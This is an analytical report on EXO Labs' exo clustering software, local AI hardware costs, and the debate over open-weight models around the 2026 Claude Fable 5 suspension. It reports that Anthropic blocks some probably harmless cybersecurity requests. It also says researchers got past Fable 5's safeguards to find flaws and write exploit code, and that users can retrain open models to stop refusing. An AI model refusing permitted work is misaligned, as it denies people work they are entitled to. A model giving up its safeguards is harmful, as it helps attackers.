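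These speeds are fast enough for conversation, unlike Cheema's run of Llama 405B in 2024, but far below what the hardware could do in theory. Kimi uses 32 billion weights per token, or 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the four Macs together could read that much about 200 times a second. One cause, Cheema said at the 2026 workshop, was that the software started many small GPU programs one after another. His team had found that Qwen 3.5 ran about 50 percent slower on Apple's chips than they had calculated, partly for this reason, and merging some of the programs improved performance by 30 percent.

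Weinbach did not think the cluster was worth buying just to run Kimi, because paying a provider by the token is cheaper. He thought it made more sense for an office to link Mac Studios that its staff already used for other work, which is close to Cheema's original idea of using idle machines.

Geerling thought the cluster performed very well when it worked, but he often had to restart the whole cluster. He was using a prerelease version, and EXO Labs fixed many bugs while he tested it. Other difficulties came from Apple. The owner had to start each Mac in recovery mode to turn on RDMA, and had to connect every Mac to every other one because nobody sold a Thunderbolt 5 switch. Geerling had seen no RDMA cluster with more than four Macs.

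### The gap in public development

Geerling also had "underlying trust issues" with exo because its developers "went AWOL for a while". They had worked on the new version in secret, and he guessed this was a condition of working closely with Apple. He gives no dates for the gap. In his 2025 talk, before the Spark went on sale, Cheema had promised a big release by the end of that week. But in October, Tom's Hardware's *Two NVIDIA DGX Spark systems combined with M3 Ultra Mac Studio* described exo 1.0 as still in early access.

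The change of license also took longer than planned. In *2024 Wrapped* (2024), EXO Labs promised "a more open license" for early 2025. Geerling reports that the Apache 2.0 license came with the December release, almost a year later.

The new exo also supported fewer kinds of hardware. In its older instructions, EXO Labs had promised support for "pretty much any device", but the new version used the GPU only on Macs. Cheema had become doubtful about some of the other devices. He told the workshop that a phone got too hot to hold during his team's experiments, and that a cluster of Raspberry Pis might make a good headline but would process prompts painfully slowly.

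After the relaunch, development was public again and releases were frequent. By late February, the software had reached version 1.0.68, and EXO Labs was still fixing basic faults (EXO Labs, 2026). The event log could grow so fast that the whole cluster got stuck, and the programs running a model could fail without warning. The same release also reduced a security risk by no longer letting custom models from the download site Hugging Face run their own code on the user's machine by default.

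### Three weeks at Nvidia

EXO Labs had once presented exo as an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, but in 2026 Cheema's team spent about three weeks at Nvidia's headquarters trying to make the Spark faster. He told the panel reported by Khalil and colleagues that the idea came up over dinner on a Thursday and that Nvidia asked him to start the following Monday. Specialists from across the company then came in and out of the room all day.

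Cheema reported ten times the performance that Nvidia's existing instructions gave for running an AI agent on the Spark. He did not say what task the teams measured, or whether "performance" meant the speed of one answer or the total output for many requests. The Spark has the same chip design as Nvidia's data-center machines, and Cheema explained that much of its software still had settings meant for them. The teams changed those settings and quantized the models. Nader Khalil of Nvidia recalled telling the company's executives that the work had required no new computer science. The gain may therefore be due more to the Spark's poor original setup than to a new technique.

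At the same event, the team showed Nemotron 3 Ultra, an Nvidia model with 550 billion weights, running on four Sparks at 30 tokens per second. Four Sparks have 512 gigabytes of memory, so the weights must have averaged fewer than 8 bits each.

### Benchmarks and local.ai

Moderate quantization makes most local AI possible, but Cheema distrusted extreme quantization. He warned the workshop that a large model reduced to one bit per weight may be less useful than a smaller one at higher precision. Some people who claimed to run Kimi on a MacBook had also made it use two of its specialized parts, called experts, for each token instead of eight. Such changes make a model faster but can ruin its answers. He was equally wary of telling an AI agent to make a model faster and accepting whatever speed it reported, which he compared to playing a slot machine. He wanted people to start with a hypothesis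 and check answer quality as well as speed. The tenfold gain on the Spark needs a fuller account to meet that standard.

EXO Labs had promised open benchmarks since 2024. By the 2025 talk it had a public site for them, and Cheema said some of the setups on it were "really bad". He thought researchers should publish poor results more often, a lesson he drew from the Millikan story. In 2026 he announced a larger site that would compare thousands of setups by speed, answer quality and energy use.

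This work led to local.ai, a website that helps people find out which models their computer can run or what hardware to buy. According to the company profile published with the panel by Khalil and colleagues, the site compares whole setups by quality of work, time and cost. A setup includes the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. This comparison is more useful than speed alone because a fast model can still get the task wrong.

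In November 2026 EXO Labs offered exo as free, open-source software for Macs, with a Linux version that users had to install from source. It can run offline once the user has downloaded a model, and it accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Ollama, so many existing applications can use it. The company also invited organizations to discuss running exo on their own hardware, but its site listed no prices or customers. EXO Labs owns local.ai and supplies its data, which gives it a commercial reason to favor setups that suit exo. Outsiders can check some of exo's speeds with a tool included in the software, but the tool does not test the quality of the answers.

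## The public case for owning one's AI, 2026

At *Frontier AI at Home*, the spring 2026 workshop where his team tried to add an audience member's laptop to a cluster, Cheema also explained why people should want a cluster. He spent only a few minutes on this before turning to chips and cables, but returned to it when people asked what they should buy. That summer he made a sharper version of the argument on a panel at the AI Engineer World's Fair, just after a government order had shown how suddenly people could lose a model they relied on.

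### The exocortex argument

The name "exo" comes from "exocortex", an imagined part of the brain outside the body. Cheema thinks AI is becoming something like this. People used to consult it through a chat window, but agents such as OpenClaw now carry out tasks for them. He expects people to treat such a system as an extension of themselves, and he asked whether he actually wanted to "rent" his brain.

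He answered by quoting Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI: "not your weights, not your brain". The line echoes a saying among cryptocurrency users, "not your keys, not your coins", a warning that whoever holds the secret key to an account controls the money in it. Cheema had worked in cryptocurrency for years.

The line fits today's AI only loosely. Millions of people use the same weights when they use a popular model. An assistant becomes personal through its record of someone's notes, preferences and past conversations. Ahmad Osman, another founder, pointed out on the panel reported by Khalil and colleagues that agents mostly keep this record in text files. Someone could keep those files at home and rent the model. They would lose little if a provider closed their account, although the provider would still receive any text the model had to process.

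The line would fit better if continual learning succeeded. In continual learning, a model adjusts its weights while people use it, so everyone ends up with a slightly different model shaped by their own data. Losing the weights would then mean losing part of what the assistant had learned. Cheema thought continual learning might take off in 2026, but he cited only a few recent research papers in support.

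Cheema gave the example of a friend in cybersecurity who lost access to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The friend did penetration testing, attacking systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses. Cheema did not say when this happened, what reasons the companies gave or whether they later restored access.

The story is still plausible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless because this helps it catch more of the harmful ones. It blocked even more of these probably harmless requests when it released Claude Fable 5. A provider can see that someone wants to find flaws in a program, but often cannot tell whether they have permission. Testers and criminals alike could use an open-weight model at home without having to convince anyone that they do.

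### Rents and competition

Cheema then described two possible futures. In the closed one, a few companies own the most capable models, everyone needs those models to compete at work, and the companies "will rent seek", meaning they will make money by controlling something scarce instead of by producing more value. In the open one, people can download good models and afford the hardware to run them, which limits what the companies can charge. Free model weights would not be enough, he said, if running them took a million dollars' worth of hardware. EXO Labs works on reducing the hardware cost and relies on others to supply the models.

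Companies that sell closed models also compete with one another, so closed weights do not necessarily lead to high prices. Cheema's prediction requires a few of these companies to stay so far ahead that customers cannot easily leave. He did not show that this was happening, though he complained at the World's Fair about giant models that cost $50 per million tokens.

Cloud companies also have a cost advantage because they serve many users at once. Cheema acknowledged that if this made the cloud 100 times cheaper, local AI would always be expensive. But he argued that one person can also keep a machine busy. Grok 4.20 runs several agents on one request. A model can also write ten answers and have a second model choose the best, which may allow a small model to match a larger one. These methods make better use of a home computer, but data centers can use them too, so they do not remove the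 cloud's advantage.

Continual learning could give each person's model different weights, so a provider could no longer read one set for many customers at once. Cheema estimated that local AI would then become about ten times more competitive. He added that this depends on how much of the model changes, since providers could still share whatever stays the same.

Open models partly depend on closed ones. At the World's Fair, Cheema said that developers had built many open models with the help of leading closed models, and that the companies behind the closed models were finding this hard to stop. He encouraged the audience to use closed models in this way while moving to open ones. If the companies stopped it, the competition he wants would probably weaken.

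Many users would also replace their dependence on closed AI services with dependence on the developers of open-weight models. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 15*, the strongest open-weight models come from China, and researchers have found that Chinese models reproduce the Communist Party's censorship and political biases. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer does next. They can also retrain it, usually more extensively than customers of a closed service can. But they still have to wait for somebody else to release a better one.

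### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The World's Fair panel took place just as Anthropic was restoring access to Fable 5. Three days after the model's release on 9 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the controls as the first government intervention that led a company to suspend general access to a model.

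The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Kimi K2.7 is a later relative of the open-weight model that reviewers had run on four Macs in 2025.

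At the start of the panel, Joseph Nelson, who runs the computer-vision company Roboflow, cited Fable's return as a reason to want secure access to AI. Later a speaker said businesses "don't want to be told what they can do by Dario" (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive) or to "get rug pulled" from one day to the next "because of some safety risk or whatever". In crypto, a rug pull is a scheme whose organisers vanish with the investors' money. The transcript does not label the speakers, but Khalil and colleagues' conference attributes this part of the discussion to Cheema in the summary it published with the transcript.

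If the remark was about Fable, it blamed the wrong person, since Amodei's company lost the use of its own product because of a government order. Still, the risk to customers was real and did not end in July. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision, and that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic, and a legal technology company sued.

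Owning hardware would not have preserved anyone's access to Fable, because Anthropic had not released the model's weights. People with a local model could have kept using it, but cloud customers could also switch to another model, since the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The episode is therefore a good argument for having more than one supplier. The case for local AI is stronger when three suppliers refuse the same customer, as with Cheema's friend.

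### The safety objection

With "or whatever," Cheema passes over the main objection to open weights, that safeguards do not work when the user controls the software. Anthropic trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, uses separate AI systems called classifiers to block requests the model might otherwise answer, and looks for patterns of misuse. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and could apply it to every user at once. The developer of a downloaded model cannot do this. Users can leave out the classifier and retrain the model to stop refusing, and regulators have no provider whose records they could inspect.

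Even supporters of open weights accept part of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, urges American policymakers to support open-weight models. The letter also acknowledges "real and distinct risks", according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Developers lose control of weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

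*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers would rigorously assess each model's risks before deciding how openly to release it. It finds that developers and countries differ widely in their safety practices and share no standard for such decisions. Such a system could delay or prevent the release of the most capable open models, which Cheema needs to compete with companies with closed models, though it need not affect a model that summarizes email.

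Cheema did not answer this objection directly in either appearance. The best reply among the things he said is the story of his friend, which suggests that safety rules can stop people trying to make systems safer. He could also argue that it is itself dangerous for only a few companies to have powerful models. Neither point explains who would stop someone from using a local model to do harm.

According to Xinhua, the industry letter answers more directly, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, that many independent teams can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Anthropic's tests partly support this. Every model the company tested could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, so taking Fable offline kept very little from attackers.

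But that holds only for abilities that are already widespread. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Releasing the weights of such a model would give attackers a new ability. Defenders would get it too, but they would have to find and repair flaws in many systems, while an attacker might need only one flaw. The dispute depends more on how quickly defenders could do this than on whether open models are good or bad in general.

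Cheema also said nothing at either event about catastrophic risk, which regulations he would accept, or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. AI Engineer lists privacy, continuity and independence from hosted providers among the reasons for his interest in personal AI. His closest statement on regulation is in the primer, which describes being hard to regulate as an advantage of open-source AI. His silence in 2026 does not show whether he still agrees.

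### RightToIntelligence.org

Near the end of the panel, Nelson warned that people were increasingly questioning the importance of open models. Cheema then urged non-technical listeners to visit RightToIntelligence.org, a website that had "just come out", where they could campaign for open-source AI and "freedom of intelligence". He did not say who ran the site, which laws they wanted to change, or whether he was involved.

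The industry letter followed about three weeks later. The 32 companies and organizations that first signed it included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which is one of the leading sellers of closed models. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

Cheema also has a commercial interest in local AI, since a business that fears losing access to Claude is a likely customer for EXO Labs. The panel's host, Nader Khalil, works for Nvidia, which sells the Spark. Nobody on stage argued for restricting open weights, so the audience did not hear Cheema's arguments tested.

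### Cheema's own use of AI

Cheema was more cautious about what local AI could already do for people, and his caution is credible because it does not help him sell anything. When an audience member asked how much he used his cluster, he said his use was "pretty low". He said he still used "a lot of like Opus", Anthropic's model, and Grok, another cloud model, though he was finding more tasks that local models could do well enough.

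Low use makes owned hardware expensive per token. At the World's Fair price of $50 per million tokens, $40,000 buys 800 million tokens. A $40,000 cluster that writes 20 tokens per second, the example Cheema gave at the workshop, would take about 15 months to produce that many if it ran continuously, and more than 12 years if it ran a tenth of the time. Serving several requests at once would shorten this, but the comparison already favors the cluster, since it ignores electricity and assumes its answers are worth as much as those of a model priced at $50 per million tokens.

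Cheema instead wants to keep such a machine at home, where it would have access to all its owner's data and the owner could reach it securely from a phone. Because each extra token would cost only electricity, an agent could run on it day and night. His own agent might search the internet for relevant news and develop ideas for the future direction of EXO Labs.

If machines did stand idle, he could imagine their owners donating the time to science. He doubted the primer's proposal to pay people to lend their hardware, saying that quite a few such businesses had already failed.

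Cheema's larger hope depends on the idea that, for each use of AI, a more intelligent model eventually adds little. Dictation software, for example, must produce the right words quickly, and users don't want to wait several minutes for a huge model to think about them. He suggested that 90 or even 99 percent of what consumers do with AI might eventually run locally, while research into diseases would still need data centers.

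This does not fit easily with his claim that people need AI to stay competitive. A programmer may be satisfied with a model until a rival gets a better one. Cheema himself doubted that AI could do much of his team's work until around Christmas 2025, when he tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Opus 4.5 and found that it could do things older models could not. A better model can expand what a task involves, even if an older one seemed good enough, and he admitted that he could not predict what the next generation would do.

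### The $5,000 forecast

An audience member said that friends balked at spending "five grand on a box". Cheema replied that he would not recommend it yet, except to people who wanted to experiment. But he predicted that within about 18 months $5,000 would buy "close to frontier level performance running quite fast", and that within two years there would be products he could recommend to anyone.

Cheema started with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model released the day before. He said it had a trillion weights, but the notes published with his talk correct this to 754 billion, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each. He estimated that the model would need $40,000 worth of Mac Studios and run at about 20 tokens per second, when cloud users were used to about 50. In the table, "quite fast" means 50 tokens per second.

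| | Price | Tokens per second | Cost per token per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheema's estimate for spring 2026 | $40,000 | 20 | $2,000 |
| Forecast for the second half of 2027 | $5,000 | 50 | $100 |

The forecast requires a 20-fold improvement. Cheema believed that better models, software and hardware could together bring a 100-fold improvement, but he was estimating what might be possible. His evidence of recent progress concerned energy: one of his slides showed accuracy per joule improving 18-fold, and he spoke of a period of two years. The notes with his talk point to a study, probably related, that measured a 5.3-fold gain in accuracy per watt from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, 18 months would bring gains of about 9-fold and 3.5-fold. Both are below 20-fold, though neither rate measures price.

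Using fewer bits per weight would help a great deal. Cheema's team ran GLM-5.1 at 4 bits during the workshop, which reduced it to almost 400 gigabytes. But Nvidia's Spark, at about $4,000, has only 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 250 billion weights at 4 bits and little else. At 50 tokens per second, without techniques such as speculative decoding, it could read only about 11 billion of those weights for each token. A $5,000 machine would therefore need much more and faster memory, or a model about a third the size of GLM-5.1 would have to perform as well as the best models. Apple had also recently stopped selling the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio on which Cheema based his estimate, so memory was not clearly getting easier to buy.

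Local models had improved. At the World's Fair, Cheema described GLM 5.2 as "Opus level" and had it running on a DGX Station, an Nvidia workstation that fits under a desk. He gave no test results, and the Station is much more powerful than the Spark. Cheema had said that "the bar is always moving", and by then Anthropic had released Fable 5 above Opus, so a local model that matched Opus would still be behind the best.

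Small models improved too. Willison (2026) wrote in November about using Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop to interpret the weights of other models. Stored at 4 bits each, its 27 billion weights need only about 14 gigabytes. This supports Cheema's view that local models can take over more and more tasks, but it is weak evidence about whether a $5,000 machine will come close to the best model of 2027. His forecast is much more plausible if "frontier" means the best models of spring 2026, when he made it.
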